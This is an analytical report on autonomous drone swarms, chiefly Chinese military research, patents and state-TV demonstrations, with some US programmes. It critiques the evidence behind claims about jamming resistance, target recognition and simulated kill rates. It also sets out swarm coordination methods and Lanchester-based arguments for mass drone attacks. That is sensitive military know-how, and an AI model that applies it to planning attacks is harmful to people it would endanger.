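Drones can bridge gaps in communication by relaying messages for each other. *Innovation from above*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a network in which a packet of data hops from drone to drone until it reaches its destination. The developers had shown this in simulation and were testing it in a laboratory with Bluetooth devices. Relaying helps drones communicate over long distances and around buildings, but a strong jammer close to the group can block every hop at once. *Review of Formation Coordination Methods for Unmanned Systems Under Communication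 Constraints* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from China's Army Engineering University, identifies limited communication as the key bottleneck in coordinating formations.

Drones could instead observe each other directly. In The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, says that drones' perception is still too poor for them to locate one another, so current systems rely almost entirely on radio.

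### Two experiments with real aircraft

*Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (Yin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by researchers mostly at the University of Hong Kong, in which four drones followed a moving target outdoors. Each drone carried a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a computer that planned the drone's route 15 times a second. The drones relied on radio to send each other their planned routes, their measurements of the target's position and updates to a shared map.

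The planning software spread the drones around the target instead of keeping them in a fixed formation. It treated them a little like electric charges that repel each other while staying near the target. Four drones formed a pyramid with a triangular base, three formed a triangle, and two took opposite sides. The software put avoiding collisions first, then seeing the target, then even spacing.

The group followed another drone through a forest at up to 3 metres a second. It also followed a runner at about 2.5 metres a second and squeezed together to pass through a gate behind him. In a third test, three drones started the pursuit and a fourth joined on the way. The researchers then removed two drones, one after the other. The remaining drones rearranged themselves each time and kept the target in view.

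The researchers also compared their planner with older ones in simulation. With a fast target among walls, a fixed leader-and-follower formation kept all four drones' view of the target clear only about half the time, while the new planner did so more than 99 percent of the time. These figures come from the best of four runs for each method, so typical runs were probably worse.

The flights tested coordination but not recognition, because the targets wore highly reflective markers that the lidar could easily pick out. The targets also moved slowly, at three metres a second (about 11 kilometres an hour), and the software predicted their movement by assuming constant speed and direction. Removing a drone from the group is a milder test than jamming, since the remaining drones could still exchange data. Yin and colleagues list lost communication as a weakness.

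The system would be difficult to scale up without changes, because each drone sends its data separately to every other drone. In the test where the number of drones changed, each one sent about 23 kilobytes a second in a group of two, 47 in a group of three and 65 in a group of four. Chinese state television has claimed that a truck-launched swarm can have 200 drones. At the same rate per teammate, a group that size would send more than 800 megabytes a second in total. Map updates made up over 90 percent of the data, so sharing less of the map, or sharing it only with nearby drones, would greatly reduce the amount sent.

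*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the drones exchange no messages. At Queen's University in Canada, three palm-sized drones circled a small ground robot that a person drove by remote control. Each drone adjusted its speed according to its angles to the drones ahead and behind, so as to space the three evenly, 120 degrees apart.

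A fourth drone played the attacker. When it came close, the three defenders left the robot, approached the attacker using a flocking method derived from Reynolds's rules, and circled it instead. When the attacker came within a metre of the robot, the defenders closed their circle and then landed to avoid damage.

The drones did not collide, and they stayed at least half a metre apart while circling the robot. Their spacing was uneven, with gaps ranging from 60 to 180 degrees. At least one of the published averages for the three gaps is wrong, because they add up to 394 degrees and gaps around a circle must add up to 360.

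The main weakness of the test is that a camera system in the laboratory measured all the positions, because the drones were too small to carry suitable sensors. The researchers added random errors to imitate onboard sensors, but they assumed that every drone could see in all directions and that nothing blocked its view. The robot moved at no more than 0.36 metres a second, slower than a person walks. The experiment shows that three drones can coordinate without radio messages if each has good measurements of where its neighbours are, but Bradley objects that drones outside a laboratory do not have such measurements.

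### Simulated hawks and doves

Researchers simulate fights between armed drone swarms because they can hardly rehearse them with real aircraft. The Wall Street Journal describes one such simulation by engineers at Beihang University in Beijing, which has close links to the Chinese military. The defending drones imitated hawks, which pick out the most vulnerable prey, and the attacking drones imitated doves evading hawks. The five defenders destroyed all five attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the work in April 2024.

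The newspaper writes that the engineers "trained" the drones, which sounds like machine learning. The story is very probably based on *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (Tong, Duan and Wei, 2024), whose abstract describes a method from game theory and does not mention training. The university, the year and the two bird species match, but the abstract does not mention the five-against-five contest or the time.

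In a differential game, equations describe how each side can move. The solution gives the pursuer's best turn at every moment, assuming the evader also makes its best turn. At this solution, called a saddle point, neither side can do better by changing only its own course. A separate task-allocation step divides the opponents among the drones.

The 5.3 seconds mean little without the rest of the set-up, because the time depends on how far apart the two sides start, how fast they fly and how close a hawk must come to count as having destroyed a dove. Starting the doves farther away would lengthen the contest without making the hawks any worse. Differential games also normally assume that both sides know everyone's position accurately, which neither would in a real fight. Bradley calls the study a relatively minor advance but notes that it models drone flight more realistically than most animal-inspired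 work.

Other research at Beihang does use learning. In *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in many simulated missions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. Their drones try to surround a faster target among buildings that block radio signals, and part of the reward encourages drones that have lost contact to restore it. The researchers report that their drones encircled the target more often and captured it faster than drones using competing methods when communication was intermittent.

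### HG-STR and the 100 percent claim

In May 2026, a Chinese aeronautics journal published a method from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an called Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning, or HG-STR. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reported that ten drones had found and destroyed every assigned target in a 100-by-100-kilometre area. Each decision took 6.6 milliseconds. According to the article, the researchers call HG-STR the first algorithm with the potential for a 100 percent kill rate.

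The drones, the targets and the area were all simulated. The original paper is Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*. Its abstract describes a program that runs separately for each drone and has four main parts:

- A graph, meaning a set of points and connections, represents the drones, moving targets and search areas around that drone. The software treats connections between different kinds of object differently.
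- A memory carries earlier observations forward, so that a target does not vanish from the calculation when the drone loses sight of it.
- A learned filter selects which messages from other drones to use when few get through.
- A decision network picks a target or area for the drone and determines how much of its resources to commit.

The result is another form of task allocation, in which a trained network replaces the bidding. It decides much faster than methods that calculate the best plan for the whole group, cutting the time per decision from seconds to milliseconds, according to the abstract.

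The abstract reports a 94 percent success rate when the drones' radio range is extremely short, but it does not contain the 100 percent figure. Both rates can be true if the 100 percent comes from runs with better links. The abstract also reports a task completion rate 37.14 percent higher than with traditional rules, but this could be a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. If HG-STR completed every task, the traditional rules completed 73 percent of them under the first reading and 63 percent under the second. Either way, the size of the improvement depends on how good the traditional rules were.

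The 100 percent score also does not show how often the software would attack the wrong object over a real town. The abstract lists drones, targets and search areas as the objects in the simulated world, but does not mention civilian trucks, decoys or friendly vehicles. A demonstration among parked tanks has the same limitation. DroneXL, a drone news site, similarly describes a perfect simulated score as a claim about the simulator as much as the software.

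Simulation is still useful because researchers can run two methods through the same thousand missions, which no outdoor test allows, and reduce the radio range step by step to see when coordination fails. They can also measure computing time, although results from a desktop computer may not hold for a drone. A method that fails in simulation will probably fail in the air too, since simulated conditions are usually easier.

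Success in simulation is much weaker evidence because it holds only for the programmed conditions, which may not include wind, damaged sensors or an unfamiliar type of jamming. Training can also adapt learned methods to quirks of the simulator that do not exist outside it. The number of runs matters even within the simulator, since a hundred missions without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. *Hierarchical graph attention multi agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of civilian drone swarms from the same university, reports validation in a simulator and leaves flight tests to future work.

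### From an order in words to a formation

Steering each drone or typing in coordinates is too slow for a person directing a group. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can translate an ordinary sentence into commands. The Pentagon's Orchestrator prize seeks such an interface. If the order is spoken, a speech recogniser first turns it into text.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UAVGENT*, describe a system from Carnegie Mellon University that starts from a written order. The steps are:

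1. A language model turns the order into a short form with fixed entries. These include whether to track something, search for it or stay in one place, as well as the shape of the formation and the spacing.
2. A language model turns the shape into a table of positions, with one row for each drone.
3. Each drone flies to its position with the consensus rule, using only data on drones and targets within its observation range.
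4. At regular intervals, a language model compares the actual formation with the order and changes the wanted positions if they no longer match.

In one simulated scenario, a police officer orders 24 drones to fly in a grid and follow three cars. The cars split up at a junction. The consensus layer quickly reassigns the drones to nearby cars, but the resulting groups are uneven and their grids are distorted. At the next check, the language model evens out the groups and restores the grids. The officer then orders one group to form a circle, one a square and one a cross, so that the cars are easy to tell apart.

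The software chose groups of equal size, though the officer never asked for them. The instructions for the first step tell the language model to record an even split only if the user explicitly requests one. Equal groups are a sensible choice for following three cars. Under the same instructions, the shape defaults to a grid if the order names none, and the spacing defaults to 2 if the order gives no distance. Any system that accepts short orders has to fill in missing details, and with armed drones, one of those details could be how far to stay from a village.

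The researchers prove a limit on how far the drones can stray from the commanded formation. If *e*(0) is the total error in the gaps at the start of an interval between two checks, the error after time *t* satisfies

*e*(*t*) ≤ *e*(0) × exp(−*λt*) + (*w*/*λ*) × (1 − exp(−*λt*))

Here *w* is an upper limit on disturbances such as wind, and *λ* reflects how well the drones are linked. The starting error fades, leaving an error of at most *w*/*λ*. The proof assumes that the links stay the same between checks. If the group splits into parts that have no contact with each other, the proof applies only within each part.

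This result covers how accurately the drones follow the intended positions. In the mathematics, the language model's error in turning the person's order into those positions is only assumed to stay below some limit. The six simulated scenarios, with 24 drones following cars and smaller groups searching for a missing person, show that the model can translate orders into positions, but they do not measure how often it misunderstands an order.

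The language model's checks also reintroduce a weakness of central control, which is that they depend on communication that can be jammed. The model must receive the positions of all the drones and targets to compare them with the order, and a jammer can cut it off from some of the group. Those drones can still hold the last formation they received, but they will miss any correction or new order.

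## What has China developed and demonstrated?

The hawks and doves at Beihang and the ten HG-STR drones existed only in simulators. The progress of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), with real swarms is a state secret. Outsiders have to rely on patents, research papers, tenders (public notices inviting companies to bid for a contract) and what Chinese state television chooses to broadcast.

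### Patents, tenders and catalogues

In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of these documents. Two dozen of the tenders and patents dealt with drones that recognise and track targets and work together in formation with little human intervention. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built, and it noted that a patent does not necessarily describe technology in use. The universities and defence firms behind the patents did not answer its questions. Because the two dozen include both tenders and patents, it is also unclear how many of the projects the PLA was offering to pay for.

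Even a tender shows only what the PLA wants to buy. The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed similar records in January 2026, describes a 2024 tender for a mobile unit that would project AI-generated fake videos onto buildings by laser and blast people with sound nearly loud enough to rupture their eardrums. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, likened it to a "fever dream" and pointed out that the PLA may never get what a tender describes. Reuters could not find out whether any company had delivered the robot dogs requested in a November 2024 tender, which were meant to scout in groups.

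Chinese defence companies and military-linked universities have also received hundreds of patents on swarm intelligence in recent years, according to The Wall Street Journal. Much of the research is inspired by animals, including ants, sheep, coyotes and whales, and offers slight theoretical improvements to existing algorithms.

Chinese civilian firms' catalogues include products that few civilians would need, such as a radio link with a range of 100 kilometres, according to *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026). A small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for first-person-view attack drones. It sounds similar to the soap-sized module sold in Ukraine, but customers there can report whether that module works in war. Hosford thinks the Chinese firm is probably still looking for PLA contracts.

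*PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming*, a paper from the China Aerospace Studies Institute at the US Air Force's Air University, describes an effort to turn the PLA into a force centred on uncrewed systems. The institute surveyed a range of Chinese academic papers and concluded that the PLA had not fully achieved either swarms or joint operations by crewed and uncrewed aircraft, FlightGlobal reports. It judged Chinese thinking on swarms to be more mature than thinking on joint operations, and swarms more likely to appear in a war soon.

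*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), by the American defence research organisation CNA, covers Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024. It finds that China has worked on uncrewed vehicles since the 1960s but has largely lagged behind the leading military powers, particularly in swarm research, and that it intends to speed up. A separate CNA article (2025) cites an industry estimate that Chinese military spending on drones rose by 67 percent after the government released its 14th Five-Year Plan.

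### DeepSeek, Nvidia and Huawei

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a vehicle powered by DeepSeek that Norinco says can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military. DeepSeek did not reply. The tenders alone would not prove the accusation, since the PLA can run a downloaded model without its maker's help.

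A large language model is poorly suited to a small attack drone, whose processor already has difficulty running an ordinary detector. DeepSeek is more likely to be used in a command post or in planning before launch. Beihang University filed a patent in 2025 for using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions when it targets "low, slow, small" threats, military shorthand for drones and light aircraft. At least part of this work therefore concerns defence against drones.

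Some of the claims about DeepSeek are implausible. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Finishing in 48 hours would give a team about 17 seconds per scenario, without sleep, and no staff could assess terrain and forces that quickly, so the human figure is very unlikely to come from real planners. The language model is also very unlikely to have reasoned through each scenario at more than 200 a second, and a simpler program probably did most of the calculation.

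Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that researchers most often use to train neural networks. In September 2022 the United States banned exports to China of two of them, the A100 and H100. Reuters nevertheless found 35 patent applications from the past two years that mention the A100. They came from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities under American sanctions with a history of defence research. These institutions filed 15 patents in the same period that mention Ascend, the substitute from the Chinese company Huawei. Reuters could not tell whether the Nvidia chips had reached China before the ban.

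Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred PLA tenders and told Reuters that the military was turning to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this, but it is compatible with the patent figures, because patents cover work done with equipment researchers already had, while tenders are for new purchases.

The ban may matter less for drones than the attention to it suggests. Developers use the A100 to train networks, and small drones don't carry it. The PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering, for example, used it to train software that finds targets in aerial and satellite images, according to a June 2025 patent. Much weaker chips are enough to train a small detector that distinguishes a few types of object, and suitable images are probably harder to get than the chips. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of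 the National University of Defense Technology admits that American restrictions have affected its AI research "to some degree". Nvidia's spokesman says that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, but Nvidia would gain from looser export rules.

### Why the PLA wants swarms

A group of Chinese military theorists wrote in October 2024 that future warfare would be "driven by algorithms", with uncrewed systems as the main force and swarms as the main way of fighting. The Wall Street Journal reports that they compared AI to gunpowder, which China invented but, as many Chinese see it, others turned into better weapons.

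The more concrete argument is about numbers. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, analyses an article of 17 March 2026 in the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, whose authors propose winning with masses of cheap drones. They rely on a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose two sides have *A* and *B* units, and each unit destroys enemies at the rate *a* or *b*. Their losses are then

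d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

The quantity *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the fight because its rate of change is −2*abAB* + 2*abAB* = 0. Side A wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*². Because numbers are squared and quality is not, a side with twice as many units can beat units almost four times as effective. For a buyer with a fixed budget, a drone at half the price is worth buying if it is more than a quarter as effective.

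Under the rule, it is also better to send all the drones at once. If 200 drones meet 100 equally good ones, about 173 of the 200 survive (the square root of 200² − 100²). If the 200 arrive as two groups of 100, the first group and the enemy wipe each other out, and only the second group is left.

However, Lanchester's equations assume that the survivors keep shooting, and a drone that explodes on its target attacks only once. A simpler calculation is more realistic for such drones. If a ship can shoot down 40 drones in the time they take to arrive, doubling the attack from 50 drones to 100 increases the number that get through sixfold, from 10 to 60.

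The PLA itself trains against this kind of attack. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), of the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, describe television footage from 4 January 2026 in which part of a naval unit played the enemy and sent several waves of low-flying attack drones, while the rest tried to stop them with shipborne missiles. They find it most noteworthy that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements. They also mention Norinco's truck-mounted Hurricane 3000, which damages drones with microwaves and which the company claims has a range of three kilometres against small drones and swarms. If one burst disables many drones at once, the weapon could offset a swarm's advantage in numbers, because a denser swarm would lose more drones to each burst.

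China has an advantage in numbers. Its factories can already make a million or more cheap, capable drones a year, according to The Wall Street Journal, while the United States makes tens of thousands at many times the price. According to PLA Daily, winning by quantity depends on keeping costs down and supplying units with a steady flow of drones.

The PLA has also long worried about the competence of its soldiers and commanders, and it has not fought a war since the late 1970s. Cheung sees a growing consensus in Chinese military writing that autonomous systems could do better than humans in concrete tactical missions. PLA Daily adds that drones do not tire or suffer from stress.

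But inexperience affects the software too. An army without a recent war has no combat footage of its own to train detectors on, and its engineers have to guess how an enemy would jam or deceive their drones. China compensates by studying the war in Ukraine. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's effort the most systematic of any outside power, though limited because China is not fighting in the war.

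### Who gets to decide

Some PLA writers are openly sceptical about giving drones the power to fire. Tu, Song and Yang (2026), writing in PLA Daily in July, warn that software may misjudge a target and cause a disastrous accident, that an enemy may break into the network, and that commanders may see what the software decided without knowing why. They consider reliability and explainability unsolved, and expect such systems to fail easily in extreme conditions. They conclude that algorithms cannot replace humans in making the final decision. Their examples are foreign drones, mostly American and Russian, which makes the criticism easier to publish, but their reasons apply equally to Chinese drones.

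Even those who want to win by quantity would keep people in charge of strategic judgement, setting objectives and reacting to sudden developments. McCauley finds the same emphasis in many PLA articles. He suspects the PLA may limit how much autonomy it allows, which could make its autonomous weapons less effective.

Other writers complain that human decisions take too long. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) counts at least four PLA Daily articles since 30 July 2026 that call for more freedom for frontline commanders. Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote in October that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to ask for approval "level by level". They want a unit's authority to widen automatically under sudden threat and shrink afterwards. In November, two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute described Delta,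 Ukraine's battlefield software for sharing target data. Ukrainian troops can strike a target in their assigned area without further approval if their superiors have delegated the authority beforehand.

These articles are about trusting officers, and the PLA finds even that difficult. Commanders do not lead their units alone, because a political commissar is jointly responsible and the unit's Communist Party committee supervises important decisions. Even Shi and Zhao insist that large operations stay under central command.

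This habit of control could make autonomous drones either more or less attractive to Beijing. Leaders who distrust junior officers may like a machine that only follows its programming. But they would have to trust software whose choices nobody can explain, and a Party committee cannot question a drone after a mistake. China's defence leaders have also publicly committed to human control over weapons, although the PLA Daily debate shows that officers still disagree about who in the chain of command should exercise it.

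### From record flights to truck launchers

In 2015 a single pilot at the Naval Postgraduate School in California controlled 50 drones, then a world record. A Chinese state company broke that record the following year. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of defence electronics, flew nearly 120 small fixed-wing drones in June 2017. Four months later one of its subsidiaries flew 200, according to The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*. The Wall Street Journal calls the early demonstrations rudimentary because the drones could do little more than fly together at a set distance.

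Chinese researchers then tried giving the groups tasks. In December 2017 the National University of Defense Technology had about two dozen drones carry out a simulated reconnaissance mission together, as The War Zone's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones* reports. In September 2020 the CETC subsidiary launched drones from a box on a truck. The drones looked much like the CH-901, a Chinese loitering munition.

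In the recent demonstrations, what the drones did therefore matters much more than how many there were. The table lists what Chinese sources have shown or claimed since 2024.

| System and date of the broadcast | Number of drones | The human part | What the drones are said to do themselves | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm-1 truck launcher, 2024 | 48 per truck, up to 200 from several trucks | Not described | Split up for reconnaissance, strikes and deception | State broadcaster CCTV |
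| National University of Defense Technology test, 20 January 2026 | "More than 200" | One soldier controls the group | Divide the roles, and keep searching under jamming | CCTV and a researcher at the university |
| Atlas, 25 March 2026 | 48 per launcher, up to 96 under control | One operator | Identify a command vehicle, lock on and strike | CCTV and engineers |
| Jiutian carrier drone, December 2025 | One large drone, designed to carry many small ones | Not described | Nothing claimed beyond a first flight | CCTV |
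| GJ-11 beside crewed fighters, from November 2025 | One drone in the formation | Pilots fly the fighters, and the drone's control is not described | Fly in formation | PLA Air Force and CCTV |

### One soldier and 200 drones

Swarm-1 is a truck with launch tubes for 48 fixed-wing drones, so a swarm of more than 200 needs at least five trucks. CCTV presented the launcher in 2024, and in January 2026 it reported that new control software let Swarm-1 drones divide tasks among themselves more precisely. Some scout, some jam the enemy or act as decoys, and others attack.

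The software comes from the National University of Defense Technology. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), the footage showed researchers watching the live status of several drones on a screen. The other details came from the narration and from Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, who said that every drone carries its own algorithm and that the drones negotiate with each other. This fits the bidding methods for dividing work. CCTV's claim that a single person "can control" more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles describes capacity, and neither Rediff nor Morris and colleagues report how many flew in the test.

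Xiang also said that the team had tested an algorithm against electronic interference, and that the drones could still plan their own routes and search an area together. That is plausible, because a drone that loses radio contact can keep searching the strip it was already working on. But the value of the test depends on how strong the interference was and which channels it blocked. If it cut only the link to the operator, the drones could still have communicated with one another, which would make a joint search much easier than if they had lost all contact.

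The test may be less new than the broadcast implied. Defense Mirror's *Chinese PLA Reveals “Self-Repair” Drone Swarm* (2023) reported on an earlier television documentary about the same university, in which a swarm learned from millions of offline simulations and hundreds of real flights. CCTV's January 2026 account also mentions offline training with simulators and real flights, and may describe the same project two and a half years later. By the 2023 figures, fewer than one training run in a thousand was a real flight, so the drones would have learned mostly in simulation.

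### Atlas

CETC's Atlas system is the best documented of the Chinese swarms, because CCTV's international service, CCTV+, published a shot list with its script. *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) therefore lets readers distinguish what was filmed from what was said in the commentary.

The pictures show a launch vehicle firing drones, drones in flight, an operator at work, screens displaying the test range and the swarm, a target marked on a screen, and a drone striking the target. The last shot is an animation of a swarm. Zhang Wei, an engineer commenting on the attack, says that the swarm "has autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that an autonomous strike will follow.

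The other claims come only from the narrator, who says that the range held three similar-looking targets, that the system picked out the command vehicle among them, and that the launcher releases a drone every three seconds. The narrator also says that one vehicle carries 48 drones, which can be fitted with cameras, jammers or explosives and launched in any order the mission requires. By the same account, nearly 100 drones can fly in close formation, adjust for gusts and avoid each other, and one operator can control up to 96.

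The 79-second clip cannot show a full launch uncut, because 48 drones leaving the truck at one every three seconds take 141 seconds. The script does not give the number of drones that flew that day. The figure of 96 is twice the load of one launcher and may be only the limit of the control software. *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, gives 96 as the capacity of one command vehicle, which can seat more than one person.

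The identification of the command vehicle is the most interesting claim, but the evidence for it is thin. CCTV showed one correct pick from three vehicles, which would happen by chance a third of the time. Three correct picks in three attempts would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time. CCTV did not explain how the three vehicles differed, whether the engineers had trained the software on pictures of these same vehicles, or whether the software had failed in earlier runs. It also did not mention any other traffic on the range that could have caused false alarms.

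The order of events in the script is also puzzling, because the system carries out reconnaissance and identifies the vehicle before the launcher opens. Unless the story omits an earlier launch, some other drone or sensor must have found the target first. In that case, the attack drones may have received their target from outside the swarm and only had to find it again, which is closer to terminal guidance than to a swarm finding its own targets.

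It is unclear what the operator did. Examining 96 targets for 30 seconds each would take one person 48 minutes, so "control" presumably means giving the group a task. In another state television video, which Hosford cites, CETC's engineers go further and say that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and "without human controls". Hosford thinks that similar claims from China's civilian sector make this somewhat more credible. Those claims do show that many Chinese engineers are working on the problem, but they are also untested, so they cannot confirm what CETC's engineers say.

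The two CETC claims are also in tension, because an operator can control 96 drones only while the radio works. Without a signal, the operator cannot call off an attack. According to the CCTV script, the drones fly in close formation by communicating and adjusting their positions to each other. If "zero signal" includes the links between the drones, they would need another way to know where their neighbours are, and the quoted engineers do not describe one.

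### A carrier in the sky

The Jiutian is a much larger aircraft meant to bring small drones closer to their targets. Kadidal reports in *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight* that it can weigh up to 16 tonnes at take-off and carry six tonnes of weapons or cargo, including swarms of small drones. Its maker, AVIC, first showed it at the Zhuhai air show in 2024, and CCTV broadcast pictures of its first flight on 11 and 12 December 2025.

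A carrier would fly small drones closer to their targets. Their small batteries limit their range, so a truck launching them has to drive close. But a first flight only proves that the carrier can take off and stay in the air. It does not test whether dozens of drones can be released into the turbulence around a 16-tonne aircraft and get into formation. The carrier would also be a large target for air defences, and if they shot it down on the way, the whole swarm would be lost.

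### Drones beside fighter aircraft

China is also preparing drones to accompany crewed aircraft, often called "loyal wingmen". A pilot would give general orders, and the drone would fly ahead to scout, jam or attack where it is too dangerous to send a person.

The main aircraft in China's footage of formation flying is the GJ-11, a tailless stealth drone. In a video for its 76th anniversary in November 2025, the PLA Air Force showed one in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft. State television later broadcast more footage of it beside J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026). The footage shows that the aircraft can fly close together, but not whether the drone kept its position by itself, followed a programmed route or was flown by a pilot on the ground.

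The PLA has begun to practise using crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. American analysts at the China Aerospace Studies Institute found that units were trying out joint tactics as early as 2024. One of these units, the Ninth Aviation Brigade at Wuhu, was among the first to fly the J-20 and worked on missions to penetrate enemy defences with both kinds of aircraft. More recently, a brigade of the Southern Theatre Command added simulated wingmen to its ground simulators, where young pilots face waves of targets and electronic interference. In an earlier session, a pilot from the Central Theatre Command flew with computer-generated wingmen against people operating real equipment thousands of kilometres away.

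Simulator training is useful before a drone exists because it teaches pilots how to work with one. But a simulated wingman does whatever its programmers decided, and it never loses sight of the fighter in cloud. If the real drone is less capable, the pilots will have learned to rely on abilities it doesn't have.

Chinese commentators disagree about how far the GJ-11's development has progressed. Zhang Xuefeng told CCTV that the drone had achieved combat capability by hitting its target with its first shot in training, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability*. One hit in training is a low standard for combat capability. The shipborne version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the assault ship Sichuan in late October 2026. Operating from a moving ship is difficult, but it has little to do with recognising targets or fighting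 alongside a pilot.

Song Zhongping, another Chinese military commentator, is more careful to distinguish crewed aircraft that direct drones to scout and attack from drones that can keep up with a fighter in air combat as true wingmen. The latter need highly advanced AI, and Song told Global Times that they are still in development and "not yet a reality". His remark carries some weight because it appeared in a state newspaper article that otherwise celebrates the PLA's drones.

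### What CETC thinks is missing

On 6 September 2026, less than six months after the Atlas broadcast, CETC's own Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an article about the state of Chinese drone swarms. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports the institute's warning that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress people, but that looking impressive is different from being effective in combat. The institute named five abilities that matter on a battlefield and rated China's progress on each.

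| Ability | What CETC says China can do | What CETC says still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed swarms that hold up where an enemy denies them signals |
| See | Several drones combine their data to pick out targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Recognising small targets against cluttered backgrounds |
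| Plan | Large groups of fixed-wing drones change formation, plan routes and divide tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
| Carry out the mission | The whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Working with ground and sea vehicles and with other services |
| Learn | Improve through reinforcement learning and simulated opponents | Learning on their own during operations |

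The right-hand column describes many of the ways war differs from a test range. Targets are small and surrounded by other objects, the enemy adapts, and signals fail. The institute's admissions are more believable than its claims, because a weapons maker has little reason to invent weaknesses in its field. It does have some reason to mention them, because it then asks for more research and testing.

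The article is not quite consistent on jamming. Liang summarises CETC as saying that swarms already recover from electromagnetic interference by themselves, but the article also lists jamming resistance among the areas where China should prioritise breakthroughs. Perhaps the swarms cope with weak interference but fail under strong jamming. CETC also complains about overlapping projects and too much hype, and it calls for frequent demonstrations and realistic drills, which suggests that the tests so far have not been realistic enough.

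A more recent record was set underwater, where radio hardly works. In August 2026, researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which also produced HG-STR, put 116 small underwater drones into a pool of about 50 by 20 metres. Guinness World Records recognised the group as the largest underwater swarm. Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash* reports that the drones performed a series of formations for roughly 34 minutes, navigating by camera alone and without human intervention.

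Aircraft would need to fly in formation by camera when an enemy jams their radio. But the drones averaged only about a quarter of a metre a second, covering just over 490 metres in those 34 minutes. A fixed-wing drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under 18 seconds. Also, if the drones used their cameras to navigate by marks in the pool, each could have followed its own route without ever recognising a neighbour.

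## What is the United States developing and testing?

American swarm research also began with flights that showed little beyond coordination. In October 2016, three Navy fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, unarmed aircraft with a wingspan of about 30 centimetres, over California. The Pentagon said the drones made decisions together, changed formation and adjusted when one dropped out. They also got into formation after leaving the jets in mid-air, which China did not attempt on the first flight of its Jiutian carrier nine years later. But a Perdix weighed only a few hundred grams, so the test did not show that heavier, armed drones could be released the same way.

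The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, then ran a programme called OFFSET from 2017 to 2021 to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city. OFFSET gave its robots jobs such as scouting a building, whereas Perdix drones mainly had to stay together. Researchers also measured the operator's workload. The Navy held trials in the same period. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes one in which about a dozen boats made very simple manoeuvres, and another in which the drones' movements were choreographed.

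### Replicator misses its deadline

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a programme to give the armed forces thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By January 2025, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) already described the programme as in doubt. Defense One reported that Replicator missed its August 2025 delivery goal, and press reports put the number delivered by then in the hundreds.

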